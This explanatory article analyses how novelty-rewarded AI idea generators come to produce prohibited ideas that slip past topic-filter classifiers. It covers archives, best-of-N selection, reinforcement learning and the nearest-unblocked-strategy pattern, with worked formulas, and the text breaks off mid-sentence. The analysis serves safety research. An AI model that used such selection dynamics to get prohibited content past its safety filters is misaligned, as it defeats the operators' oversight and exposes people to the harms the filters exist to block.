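# How AI idea generators rewarded for novelty learn to get past topic filters

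## What is an idea generator with a topic filter, and how does feedback reach it?

An idea generator is a model or search process that proposes research ideas, hypotheses or designs. Many recent ones use large language models, which write proposals far faster than people can read them, so the surrounding system scores the proposals automatically and keeps the best. A common choice is a novelty score, which measures how far an idea is from known work or from ideas already kept. Operators may also add a topic filter, a classifier that passes or flags each idea, to keep the system off subjects that are dangerous, illegal or bad for the organisation.

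If selection or training favours ideas that both look new and pass the classifier, the generator's output can improve on both counts by avoiding the prohibited subjects or by describing them in ways the classifier does not recognise. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which change occurred.

### Generator, archive and filter

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from first idea to finished manuscript and has most of the parts of an idea generator with a topic filter. A prompted language model adds ideas to an archive, the store of kept ideas, and writes a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting and an experiment plan for each one. The system then searches Semantic Scholar and the web, and discards any idea too close to existing literature. It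 codes, runs and writes up experiments on the remaining ideas by itself. One of three manuscripts that the team submitted to a conference workshop scored above the average acceptance threshold, so a kept idea can become a real piece of research with little human involvement.

Unlike that check, which discards old ideas, a topic filter discards ideas about the wrong subject. Suppose a company uses an idea generator to propose consumer products and wants to exclude gambling, meaning any product in which customers pay for a chance at a prize. The topic restriction is this rule as the company intends it. A program can't apply an intention directly, so the company's staff label a few thousand old proposals and train a classifier on them. Most of the gambling proposals in this set happen to be casino games and sports-betting apps. The trained classifier is the topic filter, which gives each new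 idea a score between 0 and 1 and flags everything at 0.5 or above.

The filter will sometimes misclassify ideas. An app that blocks betting sites for people who want to quit is not a gambling product, but the filter raises a false alarm, scoring it at 0.8 because its description is full of betting words. A savings club whose members pay in every week, with a random draw that gives the whole pot to one of them, is gambling under the company's definition. The filter scores it at 0.3 because its description mentions saving and community but no casino. This is a missed idea, meaning one on a prohibited topic that the filter passes. No threshold fixes both errors, since any threshold low enough to catch the club also flags the blocker. If the filter regularly misses gambling ideas that look like household finance, it has a blind spot for them.

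A fair test needs both harmful and safe queries, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful queries alone. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for the scientific safety risks of AI models, contains 2,400 harmful and 600 safe queries across 12 disciplines.

Error rates from such a test apply to the mix of ideas in the test, and selection changes that mix. This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose the company's filter catches 95% of the gambling ideas in an ordinary brainstorm. That figure depends on how people in ordinary brainstorms describe gambling. Once the system keeps only what passes and produces more of the same, the remaining gambling ideas increasingly resemble the savings club, and the 95% figure no longer applies to them. The size of this effect depends on the optimization pressure,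 meaning how strongly selection or training favours high-scoring outputs. The law also applies to the novelty score, because distance from earlier texts is a stand-in for what the company wants, a product nobody has thought of.

### Two ways to compute novelty

Both standard methods first turn an idea into a point in space. For text, a program called an encoder converts the description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings tend to be close together.

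One method comes from novelty search, a family of evolutionary algorithms that select for difference where others select for performance. The score of an idea $z$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $z_1, \dots, z_k$:

$$\text{novelty}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(z, z_i)$$

Mizuta, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks*, use this formula with $k = 15$ to evolve varied test problems for optimisation algorithms. They look for a candidate's neighbours in the archive and the current population combined. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, which their program raises by 5% when many candidates have recently entered and lowers by 5% when none have. Their search reached a wider range of problem types than random sampling did, so rewarding novelty does produce variety,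 at least where the features are a few well-defined quantities.

In the product example, take $k = 3$ and an entry threshold of 0.3. A phone case with a spare battery lies at distances 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 from its nearest neighbours. Its score is the mean of these, 0.10, so it stays out of the archive. An umbrella that doubles as a reading lamp lies at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so it scores 0.50 and enters. A near copy of the umbrella then lies at 0.04 from the original and at 0.4 and 0.5 from two other entries. It scores about 0.31 and also enters. A third umbrella, at 0.04 from each of the first two and 0.4 from the next neighbour, scores 0.16 and stays out. Once the archive holds an idea and a copy or two of it, further copies score too low to enter, so an idea that scored high in one round scores low a few rounds later.

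Researchers score scientific ideas in the same way. *Historical Dissimilarity*, one of the measures in the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), is the average distance between an idea and the five most similar past abstracts. But the same distance can be more unusual in a crowded field than in a sparse one. *Relative Neighbor Density* corrects for this by comparing the density around an idea with the density around its neighbours. An abstract with a density of 0.12 whose neighbours average 0.36 gets a score of 3.0, which counts as strongly novel.

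The other method compares an idea with papers that a search engine retrieves for it. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), a December 2025 paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses it as a reward for training. The program retrieves four related works and computes the cosine similarity between the idea's embedding and each of theirs (1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles). With $S_{\text{avg}}$ for the average of the four, the novelty score is

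$$S_{\text{inn}} = (1 - S_{\text{avg}}) \times 10,$$

cut off at 0 and 10. The idea earns a reward of 1 if the score is above 5 and nothing otherwise. Similarities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 average 0.55, which gives a score of 4.5 and no reward. If a rewrite brings them down to 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35, the average falls to 0.475, the score rises to 5.25, and the idea collects the full reward. An idea with a score of 9 would collect no more.

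The two methods affect the generator somewhat differently. An archive keeps growing, so the generator has to keep changing its output to score well. The published literature barely changes during a training run, and the Shanghai reward doesn't compare the model's proposals with one another, so a formula that scores well once can keep scoring well.

Neither method directly measures whether an idea is new. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity in language models, warns that embedding distances can conflate content with style. If someone rewrites the savings club in the language of corporate finance, its embedding changes although the product stays the same, and a novelty score based on that embedding may rise. Some evaluators add another kind of judgement. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, gives a weight of 0.7 to similarity with retrieved papers and 0.3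 to a language model's estimate of novelty. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a language model can also rate new wording as a new idea.

### Three routes of feedback

A score affects a generator only when something uses it. There are three common ways to use it, and "learning" means something different in each.

The simplest way to use feedback is best-of-N selection. The company asks for 100 product ideas, drops those the filter flags, and keeps the one with the highest novelty score. The generator does not change, so another 100 ideas tomorrow will have the same mix of subjects and phrasings as today's, including the savings clubs. The system's final output can still change a good deal, because ranking the ideas that pass can raise the share of winners that the filter should have caught (an effect called amplification). Vahdat, Kohli and colleagues (2025), who built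 Google's hypothesis generator Co-Scientist, used something close to best-of-N when they kept the top-rated of many answers from their system. A best-of-N system "learns" to get past a filter only in a loose sense, because a fixed generator produced the evasive idea by chance and the selection step found it.

In the second route, the system stores the surviving ideas in an archive, puts some of them into the next prompt, and asks for variations or combinations. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay the same. Only the prompt changes, so whatever the system has learned is in the archive, where an operator can read it and delete it. An idea that the filter misses does more damage here than in best-of-N selection, because the model builds later ideas from it. As an example in the prompt, the savings club encourages the model to propose more products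 like it, but as an entry in the archive, it lowers the novelty scores of close copies, so the variations that score best are derived from the club but look different from it.

Co-Scientist works largely this way. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announced the system's publication in *Nature* that May, describes a group of agents, each a copy of the Gemini language model with its own job. A Generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and a Reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty. A Ranking agent then runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses and rates them by the Elo system from chess, in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. An Evolution agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses, and the results also enter the tournament. A Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses to keep the search broad.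 A Meta-review agent looks for lessons across all the debates. Vahdat and colleagues explain that the system adds such feedback to the agents' prompts without retraining.

Reinforcement learning, the third route, changes the model's weights. In the Shanghai experiment, the model, Qwen3-8B, wrote eight proposals for each question. Each proposal could earn one point for following a required format and one for novelty. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each proposal's score with the average of its group. If all eight follow the format and three are also novel enough to earn the second point, the average is 1.375, so those three score 0.625 above it and the other five score 0.375 below. The program then adjusts the weights to make text like the above-average proposals more probable and text like the below-average ones less probable. The format score levelled off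 within a few steps, and the novelty reward climbed after that. Over the course of training, which used no reference answers, the average novelty score of the model's outputs rose from 49.36 to 62.06.

It is harder to say how much of that gain was new thinking. On a question about predicting the three-dimensional structure of RNA, the untrained model proposed a standard combination of existing tools, while the trained one proposed a "dual-branch transformer" and a "differentiable physics engine". The paper interprets this as a move towards more specific and distinctive proposals, and it may be one. But the reward was based on distance between embeddings, which unfamiliar technical vocabulary also produces. The paper warns that novelty alone can lead to ungrounded or implausible ideas, and suggests rewarding rigour, feasibility and safety as well.

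That training did not include a topic filter. An operator who adds one has to decide whether flagged ideas are simply discarded or earn the generator a negative reward. This choice affects what the model learns. Either way, the learning is stored in the model's weights rather than in an archive, so it remains when the archive is gone, carries over to new prompts, and can't be read like a list of stored ideas. In this sense, a generator has learned to evade a filter if training has made prohibited ideas that pass the filter more likely, which requires no intention on the model's part.

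### The safety test of Co-Scientist

Google has published more than most developers about how it checks a working idea generator, Co-Scientist. The system has at least two checkpoints. The first reviews a scientist's research goal before the search begins. The second reviews hypotheses during the search and removes those that look unsafe from the tournament. Google Cloud's product documentation, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, also lists safety among the things the Reflection agent examines. Google DeepMind says that evaluations of possible misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields led it to develop custom classifiers that flag unethical research goals and limit how much unsafe information is shown.

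Vahdat and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 adversarial research goals across 40 topics and slightly more than 2,000 safe goals. The system passed all the checks. This is a strong result, and the safe goals matter to it as much as the adversarial ones because they rule out a filter that succeeds by refusing most goals. However, with no misses in 1,200 independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.25% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound applies only to goals similar to those in the set.

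A larger limit is that the classifiers in this test judged goals rather than ideas. The same paper lists safe goals that lead to unsafe hypotheses as a separate risk, and this could happen in the product example. "Find new ways to get young people to save" is a good goal, and a filter on goals is right to pass it. The savings club with the weekly draw appears later, as one answer among hundreds, and only a filter on ideas can stop it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, makes the similar point that safety results for a bare model are not valid evidence about a deployed research system, because tools, code execution and web browsing give that system abilities the model lacked in the test.

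The two checkpoints also work under different conditions. A person submits a goal once, before the tournament has ranked anything. A malicious user can reword a goal and try again, but the search does not do this for them. A hypothesis may have gone through many rounds in which the system kept what passed and built on it, so any blind spot in the hypothesis review has many chances to matter. A perfect score on goals is therefore little evidence of how well that review holds up. Vahdat and colleagues call for tests of every component and every filter, which would include the hypothesis review.

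## Why would a search for new ideas move towards prohibited topics?

A novelty score measures how far an idea is from known work, and its formula doesn't refer to topic restrictions. It may still favour prohibited ideas, because people publish little on subjects they avoid, so ideas on those subjects are far from known work and score as highly novel. A topic filter then rejects most of these ideas before they reach the search's archive, so the area continues to look unexplored. The highest-scoring idea still open to the search may therefore be just outside what the filter recognises, but close enough to the avoided subject to score as highly novel too.

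### Why avoided subjects look new

An experiment with video games shows how rarity alone can attract a search. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave game-playing agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One neural network learned to predict the output of a second, fixed network from the screen image. The bonus was the size of the first network's prediction error, which falls as that network trains on more images of the same kind. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game full of deadly obstacles, the bonus rose sharply when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The agents also kept returning to dangerous objects such as skulls. The bonus did not reward danger itself, but Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents sought out dangerous situations because these were rare in their past experience.

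For research ideas, the past experience is the literature. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding what the literature lacks. The researchers collected 16,068 papers on language models from major machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2017 and 2025. A language model broke each paper into short statements of technique, and a clustering program grouped these into 273 recurring building blocks, or "idea atoms". A candidate idea is a set of three atoms, which gives 3,353,896 candidates.

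Each candidate gets two scores. Coherence measures how plausibly its atoms could appear together in one paper. A small model, trained on the atom lists of real papers, predicts each atom from the ones before it, and the score is the average log probability:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t=1}^{|S|} \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Availability measures how close the candidate is to what existing researchers already work on. A second model compares it with the published work of 39,791 authors, and $A(S)$ is the median of the ten highest similarities. The median stops one author who has published on nearly everything from making an idea count as available. Unavailability is $U(S) = -A(S)$. The program then expresses both scores in standard deviations from the average candidate, written $z_C$ and $z_U$, and ranks by

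$$F_\beta(S) = (1-\beta)\,z_C(S) + \beta\,z_U(S).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how far the search moves from familiar work. A conventional idea might have $z_C = 1.0$ and $z_U = 0.2$, and a stranger one $z_C = 0.3$ and $z_U = 1.5$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the conventional idea scores 0.84 and the stranger one 0.54. At $\beta = 0.7$, the value Artiles and colleagues chose for their main experiment, the conventional idea scores 0.44 and the stranger one 1.14.

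Favoring low availability does help find new combinations that later appear in papers. In a separate test, the team built everything from papers published before 2025 and checked the 10,000 top-ranked of 1.14 million candidates against the 2,424 combinations in their 2025 papers. Ranking by coherence alone recovered 762 of them, including 29 that had never appeared in an earlier paper. At $\beta = 0.4$, the total fell to 453, but the number of new combinations rose to 40.

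People also avoid some combinations on purpose, and these can get the same low availability score as combinations that nobody has thought of. Artiles and colleagues warn that in fields where the same results can serve good or harmful ends, a low-availability search could surface exactly these avoided combinations. A subject that researchers have studied without publishing their work would also look untouched.

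The team used only a literature in which recombining published ideas carries little risk, so the experiment can't show how often avoided subjects would come up elsewhere. They also recommend screening the combinations and the written proposals before release, which would place a topic filter after a search that has already ranked the ideas by how unlikely researchers are to propose them.

### How rejected ideas leave a gap

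Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015) explain in *Constrained Novelty Search* that an area's novelty score normally falls as the archive fills with examples from it. If the filter removes prohibited ideas before they enter the archive, the scores of prohibited subjects don't fall this way. A casino game that scores 0.6 in the first round can score 0.6 again in the hundredth, because the archive contains no earlier casino games to lower its score.

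The casino game itself can't win because the filter flags it every time, but the gap it leaves in the archive raises the novelty scores of nearby ideas that the filter misses. Suppose that product ideas lie along a line, that everything beyond 1.0 is gambling, and that the archive holds one allowed idea at each tenth from 0 to 1.0. Novelty is the mean distance to the four nearest entries. A new idea in the middle, at 0.55, has neighbours at distances 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15, so it scores 0.10. A gambling idea that the filter misses, at 1.05, has neighbours on one side only, at distances 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, so it scores 0.20. If the archive also held the flagged ideas, one at each tenth beyond 1.0, the missed idea would score only 0.10, so half of its score comes from the filter keeping its neighbours out of the archive.

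The shape of the edge matters more in real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. In *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013) evolved spaceship designs for games under limits on size and shape. They note that a distance measure always favours some regions over others, particularly when a search is at the border of what the constraints allow.

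The gap shrinks only slowly as missed ideas enter the archive. After the idea at 1.05 is added, a missed idea further along, at 1.15, still scores 0.21. If the novelty score instead compares ideas with published papers, an idea that fills a gap in the literature earns the same reward at the end of training as at the start.

### What selection does at the border

Evolutionary computing has methods for combining novelty with a pass-or-fail rule. The simplest, minimal criteria novelty search, closely resembles an archive behind a topic filter. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). They modelled it on natural evolution, in which all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, in many different ways. The algorithm gives a novelty score of zero to any candidate that fails the criterion and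 ranks the rest by novelty as usual. In mazes without outer walls, it did better than plain novelty search, which drifted outside the maze.

If the criterion is "passes the topic filter", the algorithm searches for many different ideas that pass. This is harmless where those ideas are actually allowed, but where the filter has a blind spot, the algorithm searches for a variety of prohibited ideas that the filter misses.

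The method has drawbacks that give engineers a reason to keep rejected candidates. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen point out in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) that the search is effectively random until a candidate meets the criterion, and that a strict criterion wastes many evaluations on variants that fail it. Liapis and colleagues add that discarding every failure throws away useful material, since a failed candidate may be one change away from a good one.

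An alternative, feasible-infeasible novelty search, keeps two populations. Candidates that satisfy the constraint compete on novelty, and only they enter the archive. Candidates that break the constraint compete on how close they are to satisfying it. Offspring move to the other population if they satisfy the constraint and their parents did not, or the reverse.

Liapis and colleagues tested this on maps for strategy games. A map is playable if a path connects every base to every other base and to every resource. The distance of a map from playability is

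$$f_{\text{inf}} = \frac{u_b}{B(B-1)} + \frac{u_r}{RB},$$

where $B$ and $R$ are the numbers of bases and resources, and $u_b$ and $u_r$ count the broken base-to-base and base-to-resource connections. Take a map with two connected bases and four resources, in which two of the eight base-to-resource connections are broken. It has a distance of 2/8, or 0.25. A variant with one broken connection has 0.125 and is more likely to become a parent. A variant with none moves to the playable population.

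On large maps, where only 10 in a million random maps were playable, the two-population method found a playable map in all 50 runs, while minimal criteria novelty search found one in 7. On small maps, both methods succeeded every time, but the two-population method produced more varied playable maps. These runs made new maps mainly by combining old ones. The methods performed more alike when runs used small random changes instead. Still, breeding from rejected candidates can clearly help a search produce variety.

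If playability were replaced with a topic filter that flags everything scoring 0.5 or above, the method would breed from a gambling proposal scoring 0.6 rather than one scoring 0.8, because 0.6 is closer to the border. When a descendant reached 0.49, it would join the allowed population and start to compete on novelty.

A descendant of a rejected gambling product can pass the filter either because the product has changed until it is no longer gambling, for instance by dropping the prize draw, or because its description has come to look less like the gambling proposals in the filter's training set. The selection rule doesn't distinguish between the two, and changing the description is often the smaller step. The game maps don't have this problem because $f_{\text{inf}}$ counts exactly the broken paths that make a map unplayable, so a map that scores zero is playable. A filter score only estimates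 whether an idea is prohibited. Using it to measure how close an idea is to being allowed turns the method into a search for prohibited ideas that the filter misses, even if nobody rewards novelty.

In the map experiments, about half the population was typically infeasible at the end of a run, so an idea generator built this way could devote around half its effort to ideas that the filter flags. A variant of the method also rewards novelty among the rejected candidates, to find distant regions of feasible space. With a topic filter, some of those regions would contain prohibited ideas that the filter misses. An operator can get the same effect without deliberately adopting either algorithm. A loop that returns each flagged proposal to a language model with its score, and requests a revision that passes, applies much the same selection.

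### Blocking an idea and getting its neighbour

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an encyclopedia-style article, explains it with a story. Programmers build an AI to maximise human happiness. It does useful chores until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, so they add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, so they penalise every drug on the legal schedules. It then starts to plan research into a new drug that isn't on the schedules. Later penalties lead it to pay people to administer the drug, and then to plan an advertising campaign to get people to take it voluntarily.

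The AI maximises a utility function $U_i$ and finds an optimum $X_i$ that the programmers reject. They add a penalty term $P_i$ to get a new function $U_{i+1}$. The new optimum looks acceptable until the AI's options widen again. The optimum then shifts to $X_{i+1}$, which is very similar to $X_i$ but just different enough to avoid the penalty $P_i$.

Arbital gives three preconditions. First, an option similar to the blocked one must be able to satisfy the same criterion. Second, the domain must contain too many similar options for anyone to list. (A rule against taking the centre square in noughts and crosses has no loophole, because the board has only nine squares.) Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Research ideas written in ordinary language easily meet the second and third conditions. A search for novelty meets the first only if there is a gap in the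 archive or the literature, because otherwise there is no reason to expect an idea similar to a blocked one to score well.

The attraction also lasts longer in the story than it does for a generator with a growing archive. A drug that produces happiness goes on producing it, so the AI always has the same reason to look for the next one. But once an idea that the filter missed enters the archive, close copies of it are less novel. The story therefore better fits a generator whose novelty reward depends on a fixed literature.

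In a comment on the article, a reader called Paul predicts that people are unlikely to build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because the design "looks totally doomed". He is referring to very advanced systems that people would have to trust. People do build less advanced systems with this general design. For example, Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament and removes the ones that look unsafe.

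In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers how to stop a system from responding to each ban with the closest behavior still allowed. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. When its owners forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that, it breaks a red one. Armstrong proposes that the robot should treat the bans as examples and learn the general rule against breaking vases. More ambitiously, it might learn from bans on vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings that it should not imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of examples could teach it to generalize that far, and whether it might learn to manipulate people instead. He later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

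A topic filter is already a learned patch of this kind, since it generalises from labelled examples. It works much better than a list of banned words and catches many gambling ideas that no one foresaw.

How well a learned patch generalises depends on which rule is easiest to learn. One reader of Armstrong's post argues that neural networks tend to fit simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for each colour. Another replies that this argument fails when the wrong rule is simpler, as with the gambling filter. Most of the filter's positive examples mention casinos or betting, so a rule about vocabulary fits them about as well as the company's real definition and is probably easier to learn. Learning the patch improves the border around the prohibited topic, but ideas can still lie just outside it.

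Careful human rule-makers have had the same trouble. A comment on Armstrong's post quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat on Eurisko, his program that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that they could replace damaged ships at the front. From 1982, the tournament's directors made these exchanges slower. By Lenat's account, their changes created more loopholes than they removed. For example, a damaged ship could now sink itself to avoid slowing the fleet. Eurisko searched for winning fleets rather than original ones, so the case supports the general pattern but is little evidence about novelty.

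### When the pull is weak or absent

The main objection is that a search can find plenty of new ideas within permitted topics. Of the 3.35 million combinations that Artiles and colleagues scored, only 50,036, or 1.5%, had appeared together in a paper. Nearly all the rest are unpublished only because nobody has worked on them yet. *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the space of behaviours. If prohibited ideas made up 2% of that space, an unfiltered search would eventually take about 2% of its ideas from there. This could be ten times the rate in a human brainstorm, where people avoid such subjects, but it would not keep rising. The result presumably depends on an archive that can record every idea the search reaches, and a filter stops it from recording the prohibited ones.

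Some unpublished ideas are more remote than others, though. Artiles and colleagues found that about 79% of all the random combinations were unpublished but lay within the past work of at least one author, and only 20% had no such support. A search that ranks ideas by how far they are from authors' past work favors the most remote combinations, and subjects that people deliberately avoid could make up a larger share of those than of combinations overall.

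Many prohibited topics are also well documented. There are thousands of casino games, so if the novelty score compares ideas with existing products, another slot machine will score low. The search then moves towards unusual forms of gambling, such as the savings club with a prize draw. These forms score as novel because there are few examples of them, which also leaves the classifier little to learn from, so the filter is worst at catching them.

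Whether the search moves towards prohibited topics depends partly on how the filter and the novelty score are built. If both use the same embedding, a prohibited idea that passes because it is close to familiar allowed ideas will score low on novelty and gain no advantage. The search is drawn towards prohibited ideas that pass the filter despite being far from everything in the archive. This can happen when the filter and the novelty score use different features, or when an idea is so unlike both the allowed and prohibited training examples that the filter's output is close to arbitrary.

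Scoring ideas for coherence partly counteracts the pull towards prohibited topics. A model trained on real papers has seen few avoided combinations and will tend to rate them lower, though coherence alone still recovered strictly new combinations at more than twice the chance rate. But a coherence score may also move prohibited ideas up the ranking, because they often make perfect sense and the score filters out ideas that don't. As Gomes and colleagues note, novelty search can spend much of its effort on regions that are novel and useless, and a ranking by distance alone may put a lot of nonsense at the top.

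Scoring ideas for quality can make a search more or less likely to move towards prohibited topics, depending on what the score measures. Armstrong points out that a banned behaviour was probably valuable by the AI's own measure, or the AI would not have attempted it. Gambling products can make a lot of money, so a score for expected revenue would make the search more likely to move towards them, while a score for customer welfare would make it less likely.

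For a ranking like the one Artiles and colleagues use, the condition can be exact. Let $m$ be a missed idea and $a$ an allowed idea that competes with it for a place. The missed idea wins if

$$\beta\,\bigl(z_U(m) - z_U(a)\bigr) > (1-\beta)\,\bigl(z_C(a) - z_C(m)\bigr),$$

that is, if its weighted advantage in unavailability exceeds its weighted disadvantage in coherence. For the ranking to favour missed ideas in general, this has to hold often enough that a larger share of missed ideas than of allowed ones reaches the top. The generator must also produce some of them to begin with.

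Suppose a missed idea is one standard deviation less available than an allowed idea and 0.8 less coherent. At $\beta = 0.4$, its advantage is 0.40 and its disadvantage is 0.48, so the allowed idea wins. At $\beta = 0.7$, they are 0.70 and 0.24, so the missed idea wins. The two ideas score equally at a $\beta$ of about 0.44. An operator who raises $\beta$ past that point to get more surprising proposals would make the system favour ideas like this one, even with the filter unchanged.

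## How can selection turn a filter's rare misses into common results?

If the ideas a filter misses tend to score higher on novelty than ideas on allowed topics, ranking by novelty moves them towards the top of the list. An error that is rare among all the ideas can then be common among the few that people see. This can happen even when the generator learns nothing and the filter is as accurate as it was in its tests.

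### A worked example

Suppose the company generates 100,000 product ideas, of which 2% are gambling products. The filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the allowed ideas. So 100 of the 2,000 gambling ideas pass, along with 97,020 of the 98,000 allowed ones. The contamination, meaning the share of missed ideas among all ideas that pass, is 100 in 97,120, or 0.10%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of prohibited ideas before filtering, $m$ the fraction of them that the filter misses, and $f$ the fraction of allowed ideas that it wrongly flags, contamination is

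$$\kappa = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

In the formula, contamination depends on the request as well as the filter. If the company asks for products that add a little luck to everyday life, and half of the resulting ideas are gambling, contamination with the same filter is 4.8%. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic checker. When a model got an answer past the checker within two attempts, 28% of the passing answers were wrong. When it needed five to eight attempts, 49% were wrong, because correct answers to those problems were rarer. Two language models that rechecked the answers judged only 24% and 13% of the five-to-eight-attempt group to be wrong, so a company that measures contamination with another model may greatly underestimate it.

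Running the filter again on each idea may not help much either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated checks of one candidate are not independent. A filter that tends to miss savings clubs will usually pass the same club on a second check.

The company then ranks the passing ideas by novelty. We assume that the scores of allowed ideas follow a normal distribution, and we measure novelty in standard deviations above their average. For each score, the table shows what share of the passing ideas above it are prohibited ideas that the filter missed, under four assumptions about how novel prohibited ideas are.

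| Novelty of prohibited ideas, compared with allowed ones | All passing ideas | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 2 higher, same spread | 0.10% | 0.54% | 2.2% | 11% | 43% | 83% |
| Same average, same spread | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Average 1 lower, same spread | 0.10% | 0.015% | 0.006% | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
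| Average 1 lower, spread 1.5 times as wide | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.29% | 1.4% | 10% |

In the first row, about 131 of the 97,020 allowed ideas score above 3, because only 0.135% of a normal distribution lies that far above average. For the missed ideas, 3 is one standard deviation above average, so 16 of the 100 score higher. Missed ideas therefore make up 16 of the 147 ideas above 3, or 11%. Above 4, there are about 3.1 allowed ideas and 2.3 missed ones, so the missed share rises to 43%. The filter still catches 95% of gambling ideas at every level of novelty, so the whole rise comes from the sorting.

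Written as odds, the share above a score $t$ is the contamination multiplied by a ratio of tails:

$$\frac{\text{missed ideas above } t}{\text{allowed ideas above } t} = \frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa} \times \frac{S_m(t)}{S_a(t)},$$

where $S_m(t)$ and $S_a(t)$ are the fractions of missed and of allowed passing ideas that score above $t$. At $t = 3$ the ratio is 0.159 to 0.00135, or about 118. With a gap of two standard deviations and equal spreads, it keeps growing as $t$ rises, so it eventually overwhelms any contamination above zero. A better filter still helps at any given score. One that missed a tenth as many gambling ideas would cut the share above 4 from 43% to 7%.

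In the second row, ranking does not change the share. In the third, it acts as a second filter and removes most of the remaining missed ideas.

The fourth row is the awkward one, because light selection lowers the share and heavier selection raises it. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed this case for right and wrong answers to problems with checkable solutions. When a system keeps the top-scoring answer of $N$, the result depends on whether the best right answer outscores the best wrong one. With small $N$, the group with the higher average has the advantage. With large $N$, the group with the wider spread does, whatever the averages. For two groups of similar size, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

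$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the average and spread of the scores of correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those of wrong ones. With averages one unit apart and spreads 0.5 apart, $n^\star$ is about 7. With spreads 0.25 apart, it is almost 3,000. A small mistake about the spreads therefore changes the answer enormously. (When missed ideas are as rare as one in a thousand, catching up takes much longer than the formula suggests.)

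This case occurs in practice. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and programming. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more widely spread ones, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew. These results don't settle whether novelty scores behave this way for prohibited ideas, but a pilot with small batches could easily give false reassurance.

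If a company keeps only the most novel idea from each batch, larger batches have much the same effect as a higher threshold. Under the first row's assumptions, an idea the filter missed is the most novel in about 3% of batches of 100 generated ideas, 11% of batches of 1,000 and 30% of batches of 10,000.

These figures assume that the filter is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar ideas, which is a favorable assumption. Suppose instead that gambling ideas are no more novel than the rest, but that the filter misses half of those with novelty above 3. Then 1.35 missed ideas would compete with 131 allowed ones in that range, a share of 1.0%, or ten times the overall contamination. This error can't push the share much past 2%, because 2% of the ideas were about gambling before any filtering. Shares like 11% or 43% require prohibited ideas to be more novel than the rest, for instance because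 people seldom publish on the subject.

### When a missed idea is almost certain to win

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, proved general results about best-of-$N$ selection behind a learned safety filter. They divide the outputs that pass the filter into a set $A$ of truly safe ones and a set $B$ of unsafe ones that it should have rejected. Safety hacking, which despite its name involves no intent, occurs when the procedure returns an output from $B$. If every output fails the filter, the procedure returns nothing, and this doesn't count as safety hacking.

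For an idea generator, $A$ holds the allowed ideas that pass and $B$ the missed ideas. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single new idea belongs to $A$ and scores above $t$, and define $\Psi_B(t)$ in the same way for $B$. Each of these combines how often the generator and filter let such ideas through with how high the ideas score. For any $t$,

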